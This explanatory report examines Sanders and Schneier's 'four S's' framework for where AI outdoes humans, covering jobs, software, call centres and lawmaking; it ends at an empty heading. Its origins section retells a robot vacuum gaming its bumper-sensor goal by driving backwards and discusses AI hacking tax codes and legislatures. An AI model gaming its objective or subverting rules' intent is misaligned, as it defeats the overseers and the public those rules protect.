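# Sanders and Schneier's "Four S's" Framework for When AI Outperforms Humans

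## The four dimensions and where they came from

Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders say that artificial intelligence can outdo people in four dimensions, the "four S's" of speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They use the list to explain where organisations will use AI, whether in place of humans or beside them. Their starting point is that AI is often no better at a task than a competent person, and sometimes worse. Organisations still adopt it, they say, because it does the task faster or in more places at once, covers more kinds of task, or weighs more factors than a person can.

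Schneier is a cryptographer and security technologist who has written more than a dozen books and taught public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Sanders is a data scientist with a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Nathan Sanders*, he builds open technology to help the public take part in policymaking.

### From hacking to jobs

The list began as three terms applied to security. AIwire (2017) quoted a remark, apparently Schneier's, that the trouble with autonomous weapons would be "speed, scale, scope" and whether they had an off switch. Schneier first built a full argument on the terms in *The Coming AI Hackers* (April 2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. A hack, in the essay's sense, follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, at the expense of some other part of the system. Tax codes can be hacked just as software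 can. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", for example, a multinational moves profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to somewhere with little or no tax. Schneier wrote that hacking increases in speed, scale and scope once people run finance, taxation or elections on computers.

That claim was about computers in general, but later in the same essay he applied the three terms to AI. His example of speed was an AI that had taken in the world's tax codes and might find loopholes in seconds rather than months. His example of scale was DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets, which had already helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them. For scope, he pointed to AI systems that were already helping to decide on bail, bank loans and job applications.

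Schneier kept to three terms that month in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), a short version for WIRED. In *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, published in the Belfer Center's newsletter, he explained that the number of possible hacks worried him because no government has the means to deal with an AI that finds hundreds of loopholes in its tax laws. Sanders joined the work that year, and he and Schneier restated the three dimensions in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021). They also asked what data a machine would need to find hacks in a legislature. One answer was to represent the legislature as a network, with legislators, lobbyists and constituents as points and their contacts as lines. A model trained on such networks could then estimate whether one more contact between two people would make a bill more likely to pass.

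None of the three terms describes well what a machine does when it traces influence through a whole legislature. Schneier added a fourth, sophistication, in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, an article about the book, lists all four dimensions and retells the story of a programmer who trained a robot vacuum cleaner not to trigger the bumper sensors on its front. The vacuum learned to drive backwards. Schneier told the magazine that AI hackers are not just faster or more numerous than human ones, but "a different animal." In the summer of 2023 he used the four terms together in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, where he imagined AI finding tax loopholes that depend on the laws of several countries.

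Schneier then applied the list beyond hacking. In November 2023, in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, he called the four "dimensions of change" and used them to survey what AI might upend in society. He did the same in a May 2024 talk at the RSA Conference, a large security-industry meeting, and later published the talk as *How AI Will Change Democracy*. In June 2025, Sanders and Schneier applied the list to work in an essay for The Conversation, which Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reprinted as *Where AI Provides Value*. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* followed in October 2025. A review of the book, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), quotes the four as its account of AI's general advantages over humans. The review also quotes Sanders and Schneier's warning that governments could use AI to increase the same four properties of "bias, discrimination, and exploitation".

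The list's origin in security probably explains some of its character. An attacker needs only one exploit to work, however many fail, so speed and scale matter more than average quality. An employer or a public agency has to deal with the consequences of the failures. When Sanders and Schneier extend the list beyond security, they do not discuss whether it describes employers as well as it describes attackers.

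The meaning of "scope" also changed. In the passage of *The Coming AI Hackers* that introduces the three dimensions, scope means that computers are everywhere, so a trick that works on one system may work on many others. Some thirty pages later it means the widening range of decisions that society hands to AI. In the RSA talk, Schneier said the "scope of AI enforcement" would make some laws impossible to evade, which sounds like the first meaning again. By the 2025 essay, scope had become the ability of one system to do more kinds of things than any one person can. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, then applied this newer meaning to security when it described the "scope of their capabilities", referring to AI agents. The older idea of being everywhere now falls mostly under scale, which the 2025 essay explains as doing a task in millions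 of places at the same time. The terms shared by the 2021 and 2025 texts therefore may not mean the same thing in both. From here on, this report uses the 2025 meanings of all four terms.

### What each dimension means

Sanders gave the shortest definitions in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview with the website Big Think. Speed means AI can make decisions faster, scale means it can perform more tasks at the same time, and scope means it can perform more types of task. On sophistication, Sanders said people can hold "five, maybe seven" ideas in their heads at once, whereas AI can plausibly take in many more factors.

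The 2025 essay's example of speed is upscaling, which means turning a blurry or pixelated picture into a sharp one at higher resolution. People can do this well with the right software and enough time. They cannot do it for every frame of a film, or while a video game is running at 60 frames a second, which leaves under 17 milliseconds per frame. Sanders and Schneier also list satellite imagery, video compression, robot movement and modelling turbulence in engines. In their account, these uses all need results in real time.

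Their example of scale is online advertising. A human marketer can study a group of people and predict who will respond to an advertisement. AI models make that prediction for every product, website and user. When somebody opens a web page, a real-time market prices its advertising space. Advertisers use their models to decide whether to pay that price, thousands of times a second.

"Thousands of times a second" could describe speed as easily as scale, and the two dimensions do overlap. If one copy of a system takes *t* seconds to finish a task, *N* copies running side by side finish *N*/*t* tasks a second. Speed lowers *t* and scale raises *N*, so either one increases the amount of work done in an hour. For a museum that wants to restore a million old photographs by next year, either will do. The difference matters when a single answer is urgent, as in stock trading, because adding copies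 does not make any one of them faster.

Sanders blurs speed and scale in the Big Think interview. He says that the American benefits system has scale but lacks speed, and that tens of thousands of people die each year while waiting for a decision on disability payments. He says AI could speed up decisions that the public will not pay enough staff to make quickly. But if more staff would clear the queue, the system is short of capacity, which is a problem of scale. A rough test is whether hiring would help. More clerks would shorten a backlog, but a video game's frames have to be drawn as it runs, which is too fast for any number of illustrators.

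Scope is the advantage of general chatbots. A system such as ChatGPT can discuss any subject, argue any position, and write poetry or code in whatever style or language the user names. In June 2025, Sanders and Schneier thought that such a model might not beat a skilled human at any one of these tasks, but that no single human could beat the best models across all of them. They see the value in this combination of skills. Employers struggle to find a good programmer or data scientist who also knows the employer's field. Sanders and Schneier expect employers to keep specialists for the best code and the most persuasive prose, and to settle for AI where passable work is enough.

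Scope compares AI with one person, but an organisation can hire several. A company with a programmer, a copywriter and a translator already has scope. A machine's breadth is most useful when one job requires several skills together, or when the employer is too small to afford a team. Sanders makes the same comparison with one person when Jacobsen (2025) asks him about power in the interview *Rewiring Democracy*. He says that AI carries out one person's command with more of all four qualities than any one human could have.

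Sanders and Schneier illustrate sophistication with examples from chess and biology. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, succeeded by looking a dozen or more moves ahead. Today's best chess programs rely on neural networks, which learn from examples and can account for billions of interactions among factors. AlphaFold 2, also a neural network, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a chain of amino acids will fold. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Earlier methods worked from physics, but AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and does not explicitly model physical laws. Sanders and Schneier write that nobody likes an opaque system, and that scientists would like to know how AlphaFold 2 works but use it because it is useful.

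Deep Blue is a slightly awkward example of sophistication because it looked further ahead than a human largely by calculating much faster. AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example because no biologist could have matched it by doing the same thing slowly.

### Accuracy, trade-offs and changes in kind

In *Where AI Provides Value*, Sanders and Schneier treat accuracy as a minimum requirement, since nobody wants upscaled pictures full of glitches or advertisements aimed at random. Once an AI meets that requirement, they write, accuracy "isn't the differentiator", and it is enough for the AI to be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable".

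AI can win on speed, scale or scope without being better than humans at the task, and Sanders and Schneier use the word "passable" when they discuss scope. Sophistication is different because it makes AI better at the task itself. They say that weighing more factors can give AI superhuman performance on specialised tasks, and fast predictions of protein structures would not have won a Nobel Prize if they had been mediocre. Schneier had made this distinction more clearly in the RSA talk a year earlier. He said the problem with AIs that trade stocks is that they are faster than humans, not that they are better. Computers are better at chess and Go because their strategies are more sophisticated.

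The idea that accuracy is beside the point becomes weaker as AI gets better than merely adequate at more tasks, because more of its advantage then comes from sophistication. A few months after the jobs essay, Schneier on Security described AI agents that rival elite human hackers in sophistication and sometimes surpass them.

The four advantages also compete with one another. Sanders and Schneier note that, for a given amount of computing power, more sophistication generally means less scale. An organisation that can afford *C* units of computation an hour, with a model that needs *c* units for each answer, gets *C*/*c* answers an hour. A more elaborate model raises *c*, so the number of answers falls. Cheaper computing raises *C* for the same money, which eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Sanders and Schneier add that broader scope often reduces accuracy, since AI can generalise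 poorly to tasks that are really new. AlphaFold 2 is very sophisticated but has almost no scope, while a small, cheap chatbot that answers millions of people has broad scope but little sophistication. The claim that AI is faster, broader and more sophisticated than people may therefore be true of the technology as a whole but false of any one system that an employer could buy.

The discussion so far has covered AI doing the same task faster or more often. Sanders and Schneier expect the largest effects on society where the task changes. This idea is as old as the list of four dimensions. Schneier wrote in *The Coming AI Hackers* that AI hacking would differ in kind and not only in degree. By the RSA talk, he had made it a general rule that when an AI takes over a human task, the task changes. The 2025 essay says only that the task "can change", and it calls the point where a change in degree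 becomes a change in kind a "phase shift". It offers three cases of unequal strength.

High-frequency trading is the best of these examples. Besides trading faster, computers that buy and sell in fractions of a second follow strategies that no human could carry out, and they bring new risks. The example is indirect evidence about AI, though, because these systems run automatically on rules that people wrote. Schneier pointed this out in 2021 and called them a precursor.

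Chess and Go are harder to count as a change in kind. AI found strategies that human players had missed, but the rules and goals of the games stayed the same. Sanders and Schneier distinguish between an AI that does things differently and an AI that does different things, and the AIs that play chess and Go seem to be the first type.

The claim about propaganda became stronger over time. In November 2023, Schneier wrote that AI could produce propaganda faster than humans, but that nobody knew how effective any of it would be. Six months later, in the RSA talk, he said that millions of AI-run accounts "could" fundamentally change the nature of propaganda. By June 2025, the essay says that the scale of chatbots "has changed" it by letting artificial voices drown out human ones. This stronger claim may well be right, but the essay gives no measurements to support it.

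None of the three cases illustrates scope, and Sanders and Schneier give no general test for when a change in degree becomes a change in kind. Schneier told Big Think that the answer is "very application-specific". The trading case suggests a workable criterion, which is whether somebody now uses a strategy that was impossible at human speed or scale. People can use this criterion to recognise a change in kind after it has happened, but predicting one is much harder.

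### A prediction and a piece of advice

Near the beginning of the 2025 essay, Sanders and Schneier predict that people may use AI wherever it has an advantage over humans in one of the four dimensions, even if it is less accurate, less fair or less reliable. This prediction is distinct from their advice near the end, which is that using AI makes sense when a lack of speed, scale, scope or sophistication is holding a process back. They see less reason to use AI where none of the four is the main barrier. This rule can be called the "bottleneck test".

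The prediction depends on how a machine compares with a person, but the advice depends on what a process lacks, so a machine can have an advantage that the process doesn't need. Sanders and Schneier give the example of software that suggests replies to text messages. It works instantly, but writing a text message was never what held anyone up. They write that the suggestion saves little time and takes away the message's sincerity.

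The gap is widest in customer service chatbots. Companies invest in them for scale, since one system can talk to every caller at once, as the prediction would suggest. But according to Sanders and Schneier, many of these bots fail the test. They keep customers from getting help when they should be solving problems quickly or cleverly, which the two writers suggest may be why people dislike them. Sanders and Schneier cite no survey or failure rate, so the example illustrates their reasoning more than it shows how often such bots fail.

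It is also unclear whether the bots fail the test as Sanders and Schneier word it. A company with ten thousand callers and two hundred agents has a bottleneck of scale, so the chatbot passes from the company's point of view, even if it fails a customer who wanted a refund and only got a menu of options. Sanders and Schneier's verdict depends on putting the customer's goal first, but the wording of the test leaves open whose goal counts. Another reading is that the bots address a real bottleneck but aren't accurate enough, in which case a better bot would fix the problem. A manager who accepts this reading will wait for the next model, while one who accepts the first has to ask what the help line is for.

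The prediction, that people "may" use AI where it leads in one of the four dimensions, is also harder to test than the advice. Software is faster than a person at nearly everything it can do, so almost any adoption of AI would fit. The advice is easier to prove wrong, and so more useful, because it implies that some popular uses will disappoint the people who adopt them. *When AI Systems Meet Democratic Governance*, Social Media and Politics' summary of a podcast with both authors, describes AI as becoming "viable" for governments once it surpasses human capacity in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. This version falls between the prediction and the advice, because "viable" could mean that governments will be able to use AI or that they would be wise to.

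## What the framework says about jobs

In their June 2025 essay, Sanders and Schneier predict that employers will keep specialists for the best code and prose and increasingly accept AI for the rest. They also predict that people will keep an "enduring advantage" in work where the main obstacle isn't a lack of speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

Sanders and Schneier don't quantify either prediction. The threat to jobs depends on how much paid work only has to be passable, which they don't estimate. Junior staff often write a firm's routine code and first drafts, so their jobs are probably more threatened than those of specialists. A programmer with 30 years' experience raised this point in a comment on Schneier on Security. The programmer had found that language models get about 90% of a task right, much like a developer just out of college, and could therefore replace junior developers.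 The programmer asked where senior developers would then come from in five or ten years.

Sanders and Schneier identify people's "enduring advantage" by elimination, as the work where AI fails the bottleneck test. But AI's failure doesn't show that people are especially good at that work, or that anybody will pay them to do it.

### Helping professionals or replacing them

The essay mentions both augmentation, where AI helps a person do a job, and replacement, where AI does the job instead, but it doesn't explain what determines which one happens. The book *Rewiring Democracy* covers the question in a chapter called "Augmenting Versus Replacing People". According to a later passage in the book, the chapter describes two ways AI could change a profession, either by mainly improving the work of average professionals or by mainly improving the work of the best.

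Sanders and Schneier use lawyers as an example. If junior lawyers with AI become as productive as highly paid top lawyers, the top lawyers lose some of their value and good representation gets cheaper. If AI makes the top lawyers even better, the gap widens between what rich clients and clients of average means can afford. They also think law may become more technological and statistical, which could leave fewer entry-level jobs.

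The cheaper-lawyer outcome depends on a supply of AI-assisted junior lawyers, so fewer entry-level jobs would undermine it. A profession that stops hiring juniors will also eventually run short of experienced lawyers. Firms may stop hiring juniors anyway. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that top professionals in fields like law often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives firms a strong incentive to use AI wherever they can. Tawil writes that people who expect rapid job losses think firms will still need human lawyers but may hire far fewer juniors each year.

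The same tool can also either augment workers or replace them, depending on who runs the office. AI could save public defenders time and improve their work. But governments could use it as an excuse to give each defender more cases, or to replace defenders altogether. Sanders and Schneier mention that Miami-Dade County's public defender gave its lawyers AI tools in 2023, but had no results to report.

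In August 2026 they made the point more directly, using a doctor as the example. An AI assistant could give the doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that market incentives, not technology, determine which of these happens. This is a large concession, because their framework is about replacement but the four S's describe only the technology.

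The evidence is mixed on whether average or top workers gain more. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study of customer support in which AI assistance raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15%, with less experienced workers gaining the most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues that found the opposite pattern in programming. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced ones, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

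### Programmers and the moving bottleneck

Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record much of what they do, so they offer a good test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal for engineers to use AI to double their monthly number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

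The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Each active developer produced an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. To see how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and grew with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers.

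The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so He and colleagues could not tell whether AI caused it. They estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the effect is probably smaller at most firms.

Human reviewers did not keep up with the volume of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in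 quality, though it is weak evidence about slower problems, such as working code that nobody will understand in two years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI tools on software releases and app use as well as on coding. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as a programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose,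 but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the work coming in from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simple version of one stage, with equal weight on both, is

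Y = 1 / ∛(0.5/X³ + 0.5/H³)

where X is the incoming work, H is human effort and Y is the stage's output. If X and H both start at 1, then Y is 1 as well. Raising X by 180%, to 2.8, raises Y by only 24%. Even unlimited incoming work cannot raise Y by more than 26% unless somebody adds human effort.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that writing code was never the bottleneck. In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering the software. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that coding is perhaps a third of the work. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast, because the other two thirds would remain.

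These findings support Sanders and Schneier's advice to look for the bottleneck before buying AI. Programmers sped up one stage, but much of the gain disappeared before it reached users. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it, and the company then started using AI for review too. Managers therefore need to look for the bottleneck more than once. Those who watched only the number of merged pull requests, the company's official measure, would have missed the problem with review.

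Neither study shows whether AI reduced the number of programming jobs. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and put more resources into the late stages. A firm could do that by retraining people or hiring new ones, or it could keep all its developers and run more projects. Narayanan says the data contradict the idea that more productive engineers mean fewer engineers. In every case Narayanan's team examined, the company that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure.

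### Call centres

Sanders and Schneier thought many customer service chatbots were a poor use of AI, yet call centre employment has fallen since the bots spread. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and in none of the earlier ones.

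The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump would have hit both, so AI is a more likely cause, although the comparison can't rule out other changes specific to call centres. In these middle-income countries, only about 11% of call centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

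In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times. Employment could still be falling globally, since AI may be helping firms move calls to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Punongbayan adds that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

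If AI did cause part of the global fall, this would fit Sanders and Schneier's prediction that people may use AI wherever it leads in one dimension, even if the service is worse. The bottleneck test would then be a poor guide to which jobs are safe, because a job can disappear even where AI serves customers badly, as long as the employer saves enough money. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a human answering a call at $2 to $10, and predicts that AI will do it for pennies. The post also mentions companies that dismissed call centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards, so some employers found that the bots weren't good enough.

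The bots may also have improved since June 2025, which would make the essay's verdict on them out of date. Headcounts alone can't show whether the help customers get has improved or only become cheaper.

### A premise that has aged

Sanders and Schneier expected employers to keep specialists because general models might not beat skilled humans at any single task. That premise is now out of date. Tawil describes a test that OpenAI built from common tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks took an average of seven hours each. In 83% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026, or called it a tie.

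AI has advanced further in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, so the proof is also partly an example of a specialist working with AI.

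If AI can do the best work as well as the passable work, employers lose the reason Sanders and Schneier gave for keeping specialists, though they may have others. Narayanan separates accuracy from reliability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so an employer can hand those tasks to it. Or it might fail unpredictably at three tasks in ten, so somebody has to check all of them. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over roughly two years of models, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Specialists may therefore stay on to choose and check the work. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labeled as AI-written.

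### The value of the skills that remain

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson ask what happens to the value of a worker's remaining skills once a machine takes over part of the job. They begin with two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over during the past 40 years. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

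Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Accounting software automated the simple ones, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left accounting clerks with problem-solving that fewer people could do. Scanners and stock systems automated the inventory clerks' hardest tasks and left them with counting and stocking shelves, which more people could do. The four S's can't explain why the two occupations went in opposite directions, because computers were faster than both kinds of clerk and could work in more places at once.

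Autor and Thompson then analysed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task needed by the specialised vocabulary in its description. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to fall, because fewer people qualified.

A task that is simple for one worker can be another's main skill. When AI does routine coding, senior engineers can spend more time on design, but junior engineers lose most of what they had to offer. Autor and Thompson expect lower pay for junior engineers, and possibly more jobs, as people with less technical training enter the field. Similarly, if AI takes over routine legal research, a partner's time may become more valuable and a new lawyer's less valuable.

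Early evidence doesn't favour the hopeful half of that prediction. Punongbayan cites an August 2026 Stanford study of American payroll data, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in occupations exposed to AI compared with their peers in other occupations, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers call the result descriptive, and it covers many occupations besides engineering. Autor and Thompson expect arrangements like apprenticeships, medical residencies and legal clerkships to replace lost entry-level work as training for future senior workers, if the experience is valuable enough.

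### Price, demand, liability and pace

The four S's don't include price, which can make a very capable AI not worth using or a mediocre one cheap enough to replace people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Whether faster work reduces employment depends on demand. If each worker produces *p* times as much and customers want *d* times as much, employment changes by a factor of *d*/*p*. A call centre whose staff resolve 15% more issues an hour needs 15% more issues to keep everyone busy, but customers usually call only when they have a problem. Narayanan says that AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no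 limit to how much people might want translated. He also expects cheaper lawsuits to create more work for lawyers.

Liability can protect a job even where AI outperforms humans in all four dimensions. Someone has to be accountable for a contract with mistakes or a deleted database, and Tawil notes that regulations protect licensed professionals. An employer may keep a lawyer mainly to check AI's work and take responsibility for it.

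The four S's also don't cover how quickly any of this will happen. Narayanan compares AI with electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. They took 40 years to reorganise their factories around the new technology. Narayanan expects AI to need decades too, while the most alarmed forecasters in Tawil's review expect mass job losses within a few years. The software company took ten months to double its output of pull requests, with an unlimited tool budget and a direct order from its leaders, and it had to change how it reviewed code.

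## Government and democratic processes

Schneier closed his 2024 talk at the RSA Conference with four predictions about government, one for each of the four S's. Each prediction links a task that AI might take over to a change in an institution. He described much of the talk as science fiction, though not unrealistic.

### Detailed laws

Legislators usually pass fairly general laws and leave an executive agency to work out the details. Schneier expects AI's sophistication to let legislators write those details themselves and vote on them. Agencies would then have fewer details to decide, so power would shift from the executive to the legislature.

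Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, argue that American legislators already want complex laws. They cite a study that measured how precisely federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 divided power among agencies and officials. Major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. A party that controls Congress but not the White House has good reason to leave the president little discretion. Sanders and Schneier also point to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in details that Congress left open. Congress now has to write more of those details into law or explicitly delegate them.

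In the same essay, Sanders and Schneier think AI offers legislators scope and speed as well as sophistication. They say one model can draft rules on crop-harvesting machinery as easily as on street lighting, and that speed would help a new majority that wants to rewrite policy quickly. They also compare a single AI tool to several extra staff, which is closer to scale.

The comparison with extra staff fits current practice best. For *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative. Legislators there have no offices or paid staff, so Priestley uses language models to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest changes to drafts, and asks another person to check the result. In 2023, Porto Alegre in Brazil passed the first known law written entirely by AI. A councilman had ChatGPT write it without telling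 his colleagues, who passed it unchanged. The law was about water meters, so it is evidence that AI can write an ordinary law, but not that it can write one too complex for people to write.

The prediction also assumes that AI helps legislatures more than it helps the executive. Ohio has used AI since 2020 to revise its administrative code, deleting millions of unnecessary words, according to *Democracy 2.0*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book's main ideas. McQue reports that Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered every state agency to use an AI tool to help cut regulation by a third. The Trump administration reportedly plans to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. If agencies can also write and rewrite rules faster, it isn't obvious which branch gains more.

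Robert Diab, who reviewed *Rewiring Democracy* for the International Journal of Law and Information Technology in May 2026, raises a different objection. Legislators often reach a compromise by leaving key provisions vague and letting the courts settle them. A tool that drafts precise text does little to help when vague wording is all they can agree on. Diab is criticizing the book's account of lawmaking, not the claim that AI can weigh more factors than a person. But his objection matters for the bottleneck test, because a lack of agreement often holds up contested bills, and none of the four S's produces agreement.

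Sanders and Schneier had already conceded part of this in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, where they say that Congress has powerful political incentives to be vague and leave hard decisions to others. They expect lobbyists, the courts and polarisation to push it towards more detail. The 65% figure gives them some support, but it covers only bills that passed, so it doesn't show how many failed because somebody insisted on the details.

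### Lawsuits and settlements

On scale, Schneier and Sanders predict that AI will make legal help affordable to everyone and that the number of lawsuits will then rise sharply. Suing is expensive today, so filing a lawsuit signals that a person is serious. In The Preamble's excerpt from their book, they compare this to remembering a friend's birthday, which meant more before Facebook reminded everybody. They warn that cheap filing could overwhelm the courts unless they have AI too, and suggest raising the filing fee as a person or company files more suits.

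In the same excerpt, Schneier and Sanders write that better AI estimates of what would happen at trial might instead lead lawyers to file fewer cases and settle more of them early. More than 90% of cases end in a settlement in the United States, Britain, Australia and other countries with English-style legal systems.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a plaintiff who wins at trial gets *J* dollars. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at *p*, and the defendant puts it at *q*. A trial would cost the plaintiff *a* and the defendant *b*. The plaintiff will take any offer above *pJ* − *a*, and the defendant will pay anything up to *qJ* + *b*, so they can settle whenever

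(*p* − *q*)*J* < *a* + *b*

Cheap AI lawyers reduce the cost of a trial, on the right side, which makes a trial more likely. Good AI forecasts bring *p* and *q* together and shrink the left side, which makes a settlement more likely. For example, if *J* is $100,000 and the plaintiff's chance of winning is 60% by the plaintiff's estimate and 45% by the defendant's, their disagreement is worth $15,000. If a trial costs each party $10,000, they can settle, because the combined cost of $20,000 exceeds their disagreement. If AI halves those costs, the total falls to $10,000 and they can't settle. If forecasts then narrow their disagreement to five percentage points, or $5,000, they can settle again.

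The model leaves out claims that nobody would have brought when legal help cost more. Cheaper help should add some of these claims whichever effect is stronger, so the number of claims could rise even if the share that reaches trial falls.

Schneier expects contract disputes to be the first that AI decides, with the parties agreeing in advance to accept its ruling instead of a human arbitrator's. Because AI is fast, two business partners could get a decision in minutes, several times a day if they wanted. Schneier asked whether they would lose the ability to resolve disagreements themselves or find it easier to trust each other, and left the question open.

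Schneier says that fast rulings will change the nature of settlements but doesn't explain how. One likely reason is that parties use delay as a bargaining tool. A supplier who needs cash this month may accept half of a debt rather than wait two years for a ruling, but would have much less reason to settle if the ruling took ten minutes. Schneier also argues that many areas of government don't have enough adjudicators, which is a problem of scale.

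### Enforcement

On scope, Schneier predicts that AI enforcement will make some laws impossible to evade, which will change how rich and powerful people think about them. Companies can ignore many regulations today because nobody has the time or money to check. He imagines cameras in every slaughterhouse, with AI watching for violations of animal welfare rules.

By the 2025 definitions, the slaughterhouse cameras are an example of scale because they do one kind of check in very many places. The publisher's descriptions of the book also differ in their labels. The one on Schneier's website attributes enforcement to AI's "scalability", while the one at the bookseller City Lights attributes it to "scale and scope". The labels are loose, but they matter little here because the prediction depends on how cheap each inspection becomes.

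The City Lights version also says that AI could automate "either the enforcement or neglect" of regulations. AI can't supply willpower, which Schneier lists with time and resources among the things enforcement lacks. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Schneier told Big Think that the IRS is short of money because Congress decided to underfund it, which technology can't fix.

Perfect enforcement could also make existing laws feel very different. Almost everybody breaks traffic laws sometimes, and Schneier expects people to drive quite differently if a machine catches every violation. Checking more cars would also produce more mistakes. A hypothetical system that checks 10 million cars a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would issue 1,000 wrongful fines a day. Schneier warns that such fines could be hard to contest if courts assume the computer is right, as he says already happens with breathalysers.

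### Disability benefits

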